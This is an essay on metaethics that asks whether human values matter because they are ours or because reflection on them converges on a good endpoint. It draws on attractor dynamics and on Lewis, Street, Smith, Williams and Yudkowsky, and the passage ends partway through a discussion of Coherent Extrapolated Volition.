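# Do human values matter because they are ours, or because of where reflection on them leads?

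## What is the disagreement about?

Human values are the things people care about and the standards they judge by, such as kindness, fairness, friendship, knowledge, beauty and freedom from pain. The mix varies between people and cultures. Many people think these values are worth preserving, even in a far future when our descendants, or beings not descended from us, have the power to shape the world. They give two kinds of reason. On the origin view, human values matter because they are ours. They come from our nature and history, and we have no other standpoint from which to judge. On the convergence view, human values matter because reflection on them leads to a good endpoint that beings with a different history could also reach.

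The two views usually lead to the same conclusion. Someone who holds either one will object to a plan that wipes out everything people care about. They disagree about beings that descend from humans but would reach the wrong values on reflection, and about beings with other origins that would reach the right ones.

Imagine an alien whose species evolved as solitary hunters. She starts out indifferent to the pain of strangers and baffled by the human taste for company. Over a very long life, she learns how other minds work, gives up beliefs that conflict with one another, listens to her critics and imagines living as other creatures do. She ends up with the values we would hold if we did the same. Now imagine a man who starts with values much like his neighbours'. He reflects just as carefully, and nobody can find a factual error or a mistake in his reasoning. He ends up convinced that the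 best world is one where a few great people rule and the misery of everyone else counts for nothing. We reject that conclusion now, and would still reject it after all the reflection we could manage.

Suppose that one of these two will decide how the future goes. Someone who holds the origin view, at least in its plainest form, favours the man, because his values grew out of human nature by a human route and the alien's only happen to match ours. Someone who holds the convergence view favours the alien and considers her ancestry irrelevant. But a defender of the origin view may say that "ours" means the values we hold, not whatever a member of our species comes to hold, and then has little reason to favour the man. As for the alien, we are told only that her endpoint is where we would end up too, which leaves open what is good about it.

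### Reflection as movement towards an endpoint

Reflection here means revising one's values by learning facts, removing inconsistencies, weighing arguments and imagining other lives. A landlady who believes that everyone deserves equal treatment but turns away foreign tenants is being inconsistent. If she notices this and changes either her belief or her practice, she has reflected. Her reflective endpoint is the values she would hold once further reflection no longer changed them.

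People who write about this often borrow two terms from the mathematics of changing systems. An attractor, in the simplest case, is a state that a system moves towards and then stays in. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to it. Complexity Explorer's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares this to a drainage basin, where all the surface water flows to the lowest point. Nearby starting states can lead to different attractors, just as two raindrops that land a metre apart on either side of a ridge can end up in different seas.

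A standard teaching example, worked in Dynamics of Living Systems' *Flows on the Line*, shows the same thing with one equation:

dx/dt = x − x³

The number x stands for what someone values, and the equation gives the speed and direction in which reflection moves it. The right-hand side factors into x(1 − x)(1 + x), so x stops moving at −1, 0 and +1. Between 0 and +1 the expression is positive and x rises, while above +1 it is negative and x falls. Any positive x therefore moves toward +1, and by symmetry any negative x moves toward −1. The point 0 is unstable because the slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², equals 1 there, so small disturbances grow. At −1 and +1 the slope is −2, so small disturbances die out.

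Put present humanity at 0.1, the man at −0.1 and the alien at 3.

| | Start | Distance from us | Initial rate of change | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 0.1 | 0 | 0.099 | +1 |
| The man | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.099 | −1 |
| The alien | 3 | 2.9 | −24 | +1 |

The man starts more than ten times closer to us than the alien does, and he ends at the other attractor. This equation happens to have an exact solution, which makes the reason plain. From a start at x₀,

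x(t) = x₀ / √(x₀² + (1 − x₀²)e^(−2t))

The denominator is always positive, so x keeps its starting sign and approaches +1 if it started positive or −1 if it started negative. The alien comes within 0.1 of +1 after about 0.8 units of time, while we take about 3.

So a being can start near us without being in our basin, or the reverse. Ancestry is a third property, because the line records what someone values at the start, and a creature from another galaxy could by chance start at 0.1. A person who wants to protect "values like ours" therefore has to say whether she means values that resemble ours now, descend from ours, or would end up where ours would.

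The mathematician Milnor (2006) cautions in *Attractor* that the word "attractor" describes only where typical paths go in the long run and does not imply an attractive force. If many kinds of beings did reach the same values, it would not follow that goodness had drawn them there, because a shared prejudice or a shared weakness in reasoning would produce the same pattern.

Real reflection may also fail to behave like the equation, which never changes, because people who reflect also revise how they reflect. A student who starts out trusting her gut feelings about particular cases may come to trust general principles more, and the same argument will then affect her differently. The model could include a second number for her method of reasoning, but it would then need a rule for how that method changes, and she could revise that rule too.

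Reflection may also have no endpoint. A system described by a single number can only settle somewhere or move away without limit. A system described by two or more can repeat the same cycle forever, and Milnor counts such cycles among the simplest attractors after fixed points. Similarly, a person might find that each view she adopts makes her notice an objection that leads her to the next, until she returns to the first. Her views would then have an attractor in the mathematical sense, but her reflection would have no endpoint.

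The order in which people meet arguments can also affect where they end up. Suppose that a certain book lowers x by 0.2 whenever someone reads it, and that two people start with the same x. One reads the book at 0.1, drops to −0.1 and goes on to −1. The other reads it after reaching 0.9, drops to 0.7 and recovers, so the two end as far apart as the man and the alien.

Something similar happens in experiments on the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that kills one other person. People tend to approve of diverting the trolley with a switch if they judge that case first, but to disapprove if they have just considered pushing a large man into its path. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether order and wording affect professional philosophers'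 judgments, and found that wording had a substantial effect even on them. These are quick judgments about puzzle cases, and years of thought might remove the differences. Still, they give some reason to doubt that a person's starting values alone determine where her reflection leads.

Even under a fixed rule with no outside influence, similar starting points can lead to different ends. Milnor describes a system with two attractors whose basins are so mixed that a starting point picked at random from any region, however small, has some chance of leading to either. If reflection worked this way, no amount of similarity between two people would guarantee that it led them to the same place. Nobody has shown that it does, but talk of a "broad basin" assumes that it doesn't, and that assumption needs evidence.

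### Grounding, explanation and convergence

Much of the argument between the two views goes wrong because people use one sentence to answer several questions. One question is about grounding, or what makes certain values worth promoting. Another is about why we care about those values, which is for biology, psychology and history to explain. A third is whether the values of different people or species would converge under reflection, which is an empirical question but hard to test.

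A mother's love for her daughter shows the difference between grounding and explanation. Natural selection may explain why she feels it. But if someone asks her what makes her daughter worth caring about, she will talk about her daughter, not evolution. The evolutionary explanation could be entirely correct without changing her answer.

Statements of the origin view often fail to separate explanation from grounding. *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, is typical. One participant asks about the Kzinti, fictional aliens whose ideal world contains duels to the death and females without full minds, and wonders whether human morality is in some deep sense better than theirs. The reply is that it is better "in the sense that it is ours", because a set of values matters more to an agent only if the values belong to that agent. As an explanation, this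 is close to a truism, since any agent cares about what it cares about, and a Kzin could say the same of its own values. As grounding, it is the bold claim that our values have authority because they are ours. The truism does not establish the bold claim, since one can accept that we care about fairness because we are human and still think that Kzinti morality is worse because of what it does to the females.

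The empirical question of whether all thoughtful species would end up with the same values is separate too. Someone who is certain that they would can still hold the origin view. She may say that her values bind her because they are hers, not because others share them, though she welcomes the agreement because it makes strangers safer to live with. So if she learned that other species end up with different values, she would keep her own and regret the disagreement.

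Someone can also hold the convergence view and think that convergence is rare. They might think that humans and a few other species reach the good endpoint, while most possible minds end up in different places. The view requires only that others could reach that endpoint from a different starting point, not that many do. If they discovered that human reflection leads somewhere bad, they would have to give up their reason for saying that human values matter, but they could keep the standard they used to judge those values.

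Evidence about convergence therefore cannot by itself settle which view is right, but it does affect how much the choice matters. If nearly everyone's reflection ended in the same place, the alien and the man would exist only in thought experiments, and leaving the dispute unsettled would make little difference. The more often shared ancestry and a shared endpoint diverge, the more often someone has to choose between the views.

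### Realism, antirealism and two ways of valuing

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. For a realist, cruelty could be wrong even if every being approved of it after long thought. Antirealists deny this. Some think moral claims express attitudes rather than describe facts. Others think moral claims can be true, but only because of what somebody values or would value.

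Realism is at most loosely tied to the convergence view, and antirealism to the origin view. A realist can doubt that values converge, because the moral facts might be hard to find, or because some minds might find them and not care. An antirealist can expect convergence because all social creatures face similar problems. He can even hold the convergence view, if he takes the agreement of reflective beings as his standard. And a realist can hold an origin view if she thinks it is a fact that everyone has special reason to cherish what is their own, as parents have special reason to look after their own children.

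Antirealists also need some account of moral error, since people do seem to discover that they were wrong. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* offers one that does not assume realism. A person can be right or wrong about her idealised values, meaning what she would value if she were "perfectly wise and informed", and a suitable procedure for reflection defines that phrase. Philosophers call the choice of such better conditions idealisation. A realist can treat reflection as a way of discovering the truth, and can call one procedure better than another because it is more likely to reach it. On this antirealist account, the procedure determines the right answer for that person, so anyone defending a procedure needs some other reason for preferring it to its rivals.

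A person can also value something intrinsically, for its own sake, or instrumentally, for what it brings about. Most people value money instrumentally and their children's happiness intrinsically. The distinction matters because beings with different intrinsic values can easily share instrumental ones. Two species with opposite intrinsic values may both value reliable promises, because neither can build anything without them. Their agreement about promises is only weak evidence that they would want the same world.

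The disagreement also bears on what we have reason to preserve. On the convergence view, human values matter partly as a starting point for reflection. Another starting point that led to the same end would do as well, and one that led there faster, as the alien's does in the toy system, might do better. Someone who holds the origin view has no reason to accept either as a replacement for human values.

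### What makes a basin the right one?

Defenders of the convergence view sometimes say that we need not get our values exactly right, so long as we are in the right basin. But the judgement that the attractor at +1 is good and the one at −1 is bad has to come from outside the equation, which stays the same when x is replaced with −x. Each attractor draws in half the line, and small disturbances die out at the same rate near both.

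Real basins would presumably be unequal, but neither their size nor their stability shows which endpoint is better. A large basin shows only that many possible starting points lead to an attractor, and how many counts as "many" depends on how one measures the space of possible values. If a million species happened to start at −0.1, counting them would favour the man's endpoint. Stability is no better a guide, because fanatics' values are also hard to change, and that doesn't make those values good.

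Asking the people who reach a reflective endpoint does not help either. By definition, further reflection would not change their views, so the man is as settled in his conclusion as the alien is in hers. One commenter ran into this difficulty under *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, a forum post that extends Paul Christiano's basin picture from correctable AI systems to human values. The commenter compares future people who reject our opinions because they understand more than we do with future people who have electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Neither group objects to its own condition. The commenter proposes to tell the wise people from the broken ones by asking whether they could still survive as hunter-gatherers. That test comes from biology and does not depend on the shape of the basin.

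A criterion might come from moral facts (if there are any), from some feature of the process of reflection, or from the values we already have. The third source is awkward for the convergence view. If the only reason to favor +1 is that our own reflection leads there, then the alien qualifies because she agrees with us, and someone who holds the origin view could have chosen her for the same reason.

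## What does it mean to say that values matter because they are ours?

People who say that human values matter "because they are ours" may mean that we can judge only from the values we have. They may mean that our attitudes make things good. Or they may mean that we owe a special loyalty to what is our own, as people do to their families. Each claim needs its own defence, because an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

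### Judging from where we stand

Suppose a woman wants to test whether her values are any good. If she asks whether they make people happy, she relies on the value she places on happiness. If she asks whether a wise stranger would approve of them, she relies on her own idea of wisdom. She can question any one of her values by relying on others, but if she set them all aside at once, she would have nothing left to judge with.

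The LessWrong commenter who preferred human morality to that of the Kzinti "in the sense that it is ours" argued that the respect most of us have for other people's values must have a limit. An alien's values might include contempt for everyone else's. If we respected her values completely, we would have to respect her contempt for ours, and then nothing we care about would count. So at some point we must put our own values first, and the commenter thought that our only justification for doing so is that they are ours. Without some chauvinism of this kind, we could not even say what is wrong with a sociopath who murders for joy.

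It is hard to deny that we judge by our own values, but it does not follow that those values matter because they are ours. A woman has to use her own values to condemn the murderer, just as she has to use her own eyes to see a mountain, but she condemns him for what he did to his victim. She can also limit which values she respects without chauvinism. She might respect any values that leave other people room to live by theirs, and the contemptuous alien's values fail that test no matter who applies it.

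In *The Human Prejudice*, the moral philosopher Bernard Williams (2006) argued that there is no cosmic point of view from which human beings either matter or fail to matter. Renaissance writers who thought man the most perfect thing in creation assumed that such a point of view exists, and so did Luther, who thought man wretchedly fallen. People who feel crushed by the size of the universe make the same assumption, because they think human activities fail a test of cosmic significance. Without a cosmic point of view, things can matter only from a point of view that somebody has, and ours is the human one.

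But Williams allowed for a third point of view besides ours and the universe's. We might meet other creatures whose view of our activities we could respect. We would need our own values to decide which creatures deserved that respect, but we could then learn from them that we had been wrong. People already learn from each other this way. A man whose parents beat him may visit a friend's family and see for the first time that his father was cruel. He reaches that judgment using values he already has, and it changes his values. So a defender of the convergence view can accept all of the standpoint argument except the commenter's conclusion.

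Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on artificial intelligence whose essay set off the exchange about the Kzinti, also accepts that any standard for improving on human morality would have to exist in human brains, but he denies that this is what makes the standard right. He imagines a species called the Pebblesorters, who care above all about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. An observer can see that the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles. The Pebblesorters accept heaps of seven and reject heaps of eight, and they might go to war over heaps of 91 until somebody noticed that 91 is 7 × 13. A Pebblesorter who wonders whether a heap is correct is wondering about the number, not about Pebblesorters. If the whole species took a drag that made them love heaps of eight, those heaps would still be incorrect, because eight is not prime.

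Yudkowsky thinks "right" works the same way for us. It refers to whatever human moral argument is about, roughly a long and only partly known list of considerations, such as people's happiness, freedom and fair treatment, together with ways of weighing them. Our history explains why we care about these things rather than about primes, but "it is human to care about this" is not one of the considerations. A Pebblesorter who understood us perfectly could agree that kindness is right without caring about it, much as we agree that seven is prime without wanting to build a heap of seven pebbles.

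On this account, human values matter to the future because nothing else is known to aim at what is right. Someone who wants buried treasure will guard the only map, although the map does not make the treasure valuable. Yudkowsky fears that a future built on slightly wrong values would be worthless, which makes protecting human values more pressing. Although his readers have disagreed about whether to call him a realist, he thinks the origin of our values explains why we have them but does not make them right.

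The account depends on human moral arguments all being about the same thing. If reflection would lead some people to favor strict equality and others to favor rewarding merit, then "right" has two meanings, or no clear one. Another participant in the same discussion extended this worry to the whole species, pointing out that someone with a perfectly human morality might still be horrified by a weighted sum of all the moralities humans could reach.

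### Values as what we would value

The best argument for the further claim that our attitudes make things good comes from the link between judging something good and wanting it. Michael Smith set out the puzzle this link raises in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a symposium with David Lewis and Mark Johnston (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). Moral judgements seem to express beliefs, but they also seem to bring some motivation, even if other motives outweigh it. Motivation requires a desire, and a belief about how things are does not seem able to guarantee one.

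Smith thinks we cannot avoid the problem by giving up the link between value and motivation, because we deliberate in order to act. A woman choosing between two jobs works out which is more desirable so that she can take it. Her deliberation would be pointless if she could sensibly conclude, "Yes, this one is more desirable, but so what?" If goodness were a fact wholly independent of us, it would be puzzling that learning about it moves anyone. The puzzle is much smaller if being good consists in being something we would favour under suitable conditions.

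Smith takes seriously a difficulty that Philippa Foot raised for this line of thought. Etiquette requires a person to answer a third-person letter in the third person. Someone can know this rule and not care about it, and nobody would call him irrational. Anyone who ties moral judgement to motivation therefore has to explain why morality is not like etiquette.

In the best-known theory of this type, proposed by Lewis (1999) in *Dispositional theories of value*, something is a value exactly when we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, defends a version of the theory and explains Lewis's terms. To value something is to desire to desire it. López de Sa wanted cigarettes when he wrote the paper but also wanted to stop wanting them, so he did not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when a person imagines the thing in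 question as fully as she can. "We" are the people whose dispositions to value match the speaker's.

The theory allows people to be wrong about value. A man may be sure that he values fame, but if he vividly imagined a life with no privacy, he might find that he did not want to want it. Lewis insisted that although his theory reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology, it does not make whatever we think about value true. Elsewhere he called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles", a phrase Nolan highlights in *What Would Lewis Do?* (2021). The theory also does not guarantee that people will pursue what is valuable. If something is a value, then one of "us" who imagines it fully will value it. She will desire it if she desires as she wants to, and pursue it if she is rational and no other desire outweighs this one. Weakness of will or tiredness can interfere at any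 of these steps.

Sharon Street starts from the individual. On her view, which she calls Humean constructivism, a claim about what someone has reason to do is true if it follows from that person's own values together with the ordinary facts. Some philosophers in Kant's tradition think that anyone who values anything at all must, on pain of inconsistency, respect other people. Street denies this. She thinks nothing so definite follows from valuing as such, and that people who start from different values may end up with different reasons. (Her "Darwinian dilemma" for realists is a separate argument.)

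The hardest case for this view is the ideally coherent Caligula, a character Street takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. He wants above all to make other people suffer, knows all the facts and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Street accepts that, on her view, he has good reason to torture people. But she argues that he would be very unlike the real Roman emperor, who presumably had friends and fears and wanted people to admire him. Torture would have conflicted with much of what the real Caligula valued, so he would have had reason to stop. To imagine someone whose values consistently favour torture, we have to remove all of that, and the result is more like a visitor from another planet than a cruel Roman. We can still hate what he does and stop him by force, but we can't say that he has misunderstood his own reasons.

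This weakens the example, because much of our confidence that cruel people have reason to stop comes from real cruel people, who care about other things too. But some of the difficulty remains, because the victim's pain seems to count against the torture whether or not the torturer minds it. Street can say that it counts for us, but her critics reply that it should count for him too, and that he is failing to see something. The man who wants a few great people to rule poses a milder version of the same problem, since on her view he has no reason to change his mind.

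### If we had prized cruelty

Suppose our ancestors had lived in conditions that rewarded cruelty, and that we prized it even after imagining it as fully as we could. If our attitudes make things good, it seems that cruelty would have been good. Most people find this incredible and think that cruelty would have been just as bad as it is now, but that we would have been unable to see it. Philosophers call this objection modal because it concerns what would have been true in another possible world. Lewis said his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but that it "comes too close for comfort".

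The usual reply fixes "our values" to the ones we actually have. Let V(w) stand for the things that people in a possible world w would value under ideal conditions. Call our own world a and the cruel world c. Cruelty belongs to V(c) but not to V(a). The theory then has two readings:

Varying: x is good in w if and only if x belongs to V(w).

Fixed: x is good in w if and only if x belongs to V(a).

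On the fixed reading, we still use our own standard when we describe the cruel world. A woman in Lisbon does something similar when she says, "If I had moved to Tokyo, I would live far from here." By "here" she means Lisbon, even though she is talking about a life in Tokyo.

For some words the varying reading is plainly better. López de Sa asks whether *The Simpsons* would still be funny if everyone's sense of humour had been completely different, and thinks hardly anyone would insist that it would. He extends the point to "good" with the example of a white lie that a friend tells him. He supposes that we would value this lie on reflection, but that in a world otherwise as much like ours as possible, we would be stricter and would not. His intuition is that the lie would not be good there. He admits that many people do not share such intuitions. A white lie is also an easy case for him, since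 it is much harder to believe that torture would be good in a world where people liked it.

The fixed reading avoids that result, but it has costs of its own.

| | Varying | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Is cruelty good in the cruel world? | Yes | No |
| Do people there speak truly when they call cruelty "good"? | Yes | Yes |
| If they reflected fully, would they want what is good? | Yes | Not always |

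López de Sa's own objection to fixing rests on the last row. The theory was attractive mainly because it explained why goodness moves people. On the fixed reading, kindness is good even in the cruel world, where people could imagine it as fully as possible and feel nothing. The link between goodness and motivation then holds for us but is no longer necessary. A defender can say that this is enough, because we can still know without investigation that what is good would move us. López de Sa mentions this reply but thinks it gives up part of our idea of value.

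The middle row matters more to the original objection. People in the cruel world can also fix "good" to their own values, just as people in Tokyo can call Tokyo "here". They can then say that kindness would have been bad even if they had evolved to love it, and they speak as truly as we do when we say the same of cruelty. The fixed reading therefore answers the objection as worded, since a defender can honestly deny that cruelty would have been good. But the objector wanted to know what kindness has that cruelty lacks, other than our approval, and she still has no answer. Lewis himself thought that fixing the reference this way makes the worry harder to express without removing it.

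Yudkowsky can also say that the cruel people's word does not mean "good" any more than the Pebblesorters' word does, so they are not saying anything true about goodness. And he can point to what kindness does for the people who receive it. But then we and the cruel people do not disagree about what is good, since we are talking about different things. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth, to make this seem wrong. In it, people much like us use "good" to praise and to decide how to live, as we do, but different features govern their use of the word. They seem to disagree with us, not merely to use a word that sounds like ours. Yudkowsky could reply that the two sides have opposed plans but not opposed beliefs, and that opposed plans are enough to cause a war.

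His answer also implies that our attitudes are not part of what makes things valuable. If kindness is good because of what it does for people, our valuing it explains why we promote it but adds nothing to its goodness. Someone who wants to say that our attitudes make things good has to stay closer to Lewis or Street, and then has to explain to the objector why our valuing something should be enough to make it good.

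### Loyalty to what is our own

A mother can have reasons to look after her own daughter that she does not have for other children, even if she does not think her daughter is better than them. Similarly, partiality about human values holds that we can have special reason to stand by our own values while admitting that another species' values may be as good. The modal objection, that we would have stood by different values if those had been ours, does not undermine this view. The mother would likewise have owed her loyalty to a different daughter if she had had one instead, and few people find that troubling.

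Williams defends partiality towards human beings. When we hear that there are people in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking how clever they are. Critics suspect that we must think human beings are more important than other animals in an absolute sense. Williams replies that we need only think they are more important to us.

In questions about killing, the philosopher Peter Singer would replace "human being" with "person", meaning a creature with such properties as self-awareness and rationality, and would check for these case by case. Williams asks why those properties should carry moral weight if being human does not. If the reason is that we prize them, the same reason applies to human beings, whom we also prize. If the reason is that the world is simply better for containing those properties, that judgment is again made from the cosmic point of view.

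Singer's other answer, as a utilitarian, is that suffering is what finally matters and that persons can suffer in special ways. Utilitarians often appeal to an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally and so corrects our bias. Williams replies that anyone who really took on all the world's suffering, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. He concludes that we can stay sane only because our sympathy is limited. His argument falls short because a judge can give a stranger's claim the same weight as her brother's without feeling the stranger's grief, and an observer who also took in the world's joys might not want to destroy it.

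Lewis's ethics was also partial, though this was separate from his theory of value. He believed that all possible worlds are real, so he had to say whether the evils in other worlds matter to morality in ours. Nolan quotes his reply that even an ethics confined to our own world is probably too universal, and is "a betrayal of our particular affections". Nolan adds that Lewis used "egocentric" broadly, to include concern for one's family, country or whole planet. A person can therefore be loyal to her own and still care about a great many creatures.

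G. A. Cohen, a socialist political philosopher, defended a different sort of partiality in his essay "Rescuing Conservatism". He thought we have reason to keep existing things of value even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. In his view, valuing a thing involves wanting that very thing to survive, whereas someone who cares only about how much value there is should be glad to exchange it for something better. He also described valuing something because of its connection with oneself, as he valued an old eraser that he had used for most of his career and would not have traded for a better one.

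Roughly, if an existing thing has value v and its replacement would have value r, a maximiser swaps them whenever r > v, while Cohen's conservative does so only when r > v + k, where k is the extra weight she gives to what already exists. This weight is finite, so a large enough gain can justify the loss, and Cohen did not mean the weight to protect injustice.

Friendship, music and mourning the dead are existing practices of value. If someone offered to replace them all with alien practices that were slightly better even by our own standards, Cohen's view would give us a reason to refuse. But that reason presupposes that our practices are valuable, so it cannot show that they are. It also applies to an alien civilisation that already exists, which we would have reason not to replace with a slightly better human one. Only the sort of attachment Cohen had to his eraser is special to the owner,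 since nobody else had reason to care about the eraser in the way he did.

Loyalty to human beings also differs from loyalty to human values. A father can stand by a son whose opinions he loathes. If we are loyal to our species, we should care what happens to a man who thinks that most people's misery counts for nothing. But we should also care about the people whose misery he dismisses, and that is a good reason to keep him away from power.

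### Is this loyalty a prejudice?

Critics of the preference for human beings call it "speciesism" to compare it to racism, since racists also favour their own. Williams answers that few racists ever treated "he's black" as a reason in itself. At first they simply discriminated. When they had to justify this to outsiders, or to themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character, which helped maintain the system. By contrast, we openly give "it's a human being" as a reason, without backing it up with facts about language or technology. Humans do differ from animals in these ways, but it is hard to see what that has to do with eating animals and not eating people.

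Williams admits that this difference does not prove that the preference is innocent, and it may not even count in its favour. Suppose an island's upper caste never claims to be cleverer or more virtuous than the lower one. When its members give each other the best land, they say "he's one of us" and see no need to add anything. Their preference is unjust, even though it has the same structure that Williams finds in ours.

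Williams's other reply deals with the island better. A white man who thinks that the only question about other races is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because those people can speak for themselves and have views about how he should behave. Other animals can neither ask for a justification nor understand one, so the only question in their case is how we should treat them. The lower caste can object to how the land is shared, and the upper caste owes it an answer. None of this justifies cruelty to animals. Williams says that human beings act as their trustees and that critics of speciesism are often right about particular policies.

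But that reply does not protect a preference for humans over aliens who can argue. Williams says that anyone who thought the only question about such visitors was how to treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem. In one of his stories, the aliens are benevolent and reasonable, and have long run peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture makes a society unstable, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate on principle, while others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams compares the resisters' loyalty to a Basque separatist's loyalty to the Basques, and thinks that we rely on loyalty to our species all the time. We have never had to spell it out because no other creature we know could appeal to loyalty to its own species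 in reply.

He then challenges the collaborators, who rely on principles they share with the aliens. Suppose the aliens studied our history and concluded that we are beyond reform and that this part of the universe would be better without us. The collaborators might object, but they could not rule out that their reluctance was another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

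The story shows that someone who disowns every loyalty might agree to her own removal, but not that she would have to. The principles she shares with the aliens may forbid killing anyone who wants to live, in which case she can oppose exterminating humanity on the same grounds as exterminating the aliens. And any group can ask its members which side they are on, as the upper caste on the island could ask a member who wanted to share the land. Since loyalty can serve an unjust cause as easily as a just one, we need some other way to decide when to act on it.

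Family loyalty suggests a limit to how far we may favour what is ours. A mother may spend her evenings reading to her own daughter, but she may not rig an exam so that her daughter beats the other children. By the same reasoning, we may take special care to preserve human ways of life, but we may not take another civilisation's world to make room for them.

### Who are "we"?

Every version of the origin view needs an account of who "we" are, and that account can reverse which candidate the view favours. On López de Sa's reading of Lewis, "we" are those who are disposed to value as the speaker does under ideal conditions. If we count a long life of careful reflection as ideal conditions, which is more than Lewis required, then the alien who ends up with our values is one of us and the man is not. A theory that seems to defend values because they are ours would then favour the same candidate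 as the convergence view.

If values are what we are disposed to value, and "we" means everybody, there may be no values at all, because people's dispositions may differ so much that nothing appeals to everyone. Andy Egan sets out this problem in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (2012). We can avoid it by shrinking the group, but then there are separate values for me and for you, and two people who seem to be arguing about cruelty may both be right about their own values. Egan favours a relativist theory on which a judgement of value is a judgement about oneself, as "I am late" is. Two people who think "I am late" think the same thing in one sense, although one may be right and the other wrong. In the same way, two people arguing about cruelty can accept or reject the same thought, but the right answer may differ between them.

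Values could also be ours because they belong to our culture. David Velleman, in *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (2013), argues that a relativist must treat a community's norms as fundamental rather than as a means to something else, such as staying out of trouble. On his account, an anthropologist can report that an act is wrong for members of a community, but that fact guides action only when a member takes the community's perspective for granted and thinks simply that the act is wrong. Similarly, a traveller can know that the 9:15 is about to leave and stay in her seat in the café until she realises that it is her train. This explains how a local norm can feel like more than a local fact. But the view still faces a familiar problem, which is that someone who opposes slavery in a society whose norms permit it seems to be mistaken by definition unless she can appeal to another of that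 society's norms, and some reformers have had little to appeal to. Most people also belong to several communities, whose norms may conflict.

Taking "we" to be the species avoids some of this, because the species includes the slave and the reformer as well as the slaveholder. But it also includes the man. Williams says that human values are more than values we happen to have, since they express our humanity. One could use this to exclude the man's conclusions by arguing that contempt for most people's suffering expresses nothing central to being human. But contempt for outsiders is also a very human trait. To say that kindness expresses our humanity and contempt does not, we have to choose among human traits, and it is hard to see how to do that without already preferring kindness.

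The widest group that could count as "us" by origin is all evolved social minds, meaning creatures whose ancestors had to live with others of their kind and perhaps raise young together. Someone might draw the line there because such creatures tend to care about one another, but that is also a reason to include the alien. Her ancestors hunted alone, so she falls outside the group, yet she has come to care about others as much as we would after the same reflection.

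## What does it mean to say that values matter because of where reflection leads?

The alien's ancestors hunted alone, but on the convergence view that does not count against her, because she reached good values through reflection. A defender of the view has to say who must reflect, under what conditions, and whether everyone who reflects has to end up agreeing. The best-known accounts of reflection differ on these questions, and some provide very little support for the convergence view.

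*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, considers the view that an act is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. If that were true, nobody could be mistaken about right and wrong, so nobody could make moral progress and reflection would have no purpose. We can avoid this result by asking what people would approve of under better conditions. People also tend to trust the attitudes they form when they know more. Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) gives the example of someone who wants to see a man hanged, then learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. The later attitude seems better, apparently because of the new information.

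### Who reflects, and do they have to agree?

The political philosopher John Rawls described reflection as adjusting particular judgements and general principles to each other. A person starts with the judgements she trusts most, such as those she makes calmly and with nothing to gain, and looks for principles that would account for them. Suppose a nurse thinks that hospitals should always save as many lives as they can, but also that a surgeon must not kill one patient to give his organs to five others. She can revise the principle or give up the judgement, depending on which she finds more credible, and she continues until her principles and judgements agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. In a more demanding version, she also has to consider rival moral theories and the arguments for them. Rawls allowed that people might reach different equilibria and end up divided between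 a few traditional moral theories.

Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if and only if every ideal observer would approve of it. An ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, is consistent, and has no favourites or personal stake, but is otherwise a normal person. Firth did not include moral knowledge, since if an observer approved of acts because she already knew they were right, her approval could not explain what makes them right. If "normal" means normal for a human being, the result depends partly on human nature, and an observer with the alien's original psychology might not qualify, however much she knew.

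Peter Railton gives an account of what is good for a particular person. He imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk because it would remind him of home. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. On this account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because a version of him who knew everything about his situation and made no mistakes in reasoning would want the real Lonnie to drink them. The account relies on what the informed Lonnie wants for the real one, so buying a guidebook could be good for the real Lonnie even though the informed one has no use for it. Each person has an informed version of himself as an advisor, and different people's advisors need not agree about anything.

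Michael Smith, who set out the puzzle about moral judgement and motivation, requires far more agreement. In his view, what we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has deliberated well, which includes making her desires fit together. Smith claims that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. He supports this with the way we argue. If two sisters disagree about whether to report their brother to the police, neither will be satisfied to hear that one of them has a reason to do it and the other does not. They look for a consideration that should move them both. Smith accepts that if there are generally no such considerations in moral disputes, our talk of moral reasons rests on a mistake.

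The man who wants a few great people to rule is a problem for this account. If he is as free of error as he seems, then fully rational people do not converge on whether most people's misery matters, so nobody has a reason, in Smith's sense, to care about it. It would be strange if one person's dissent could take away everyone else's reasons. Smith would probably answer that the man has made a mistake nobody has found yet. Smith may be right, but he needs grounds for saying so other than the man's conclusion. Street thinks that different starting values can lead to different reasons, and so would not expect Smith to find any.

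The most elaborate proposal comes from outside academic philosophy. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that people should design a very powerful AI to first work out what humanity would want under better conditions. His example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred wants in this sense.

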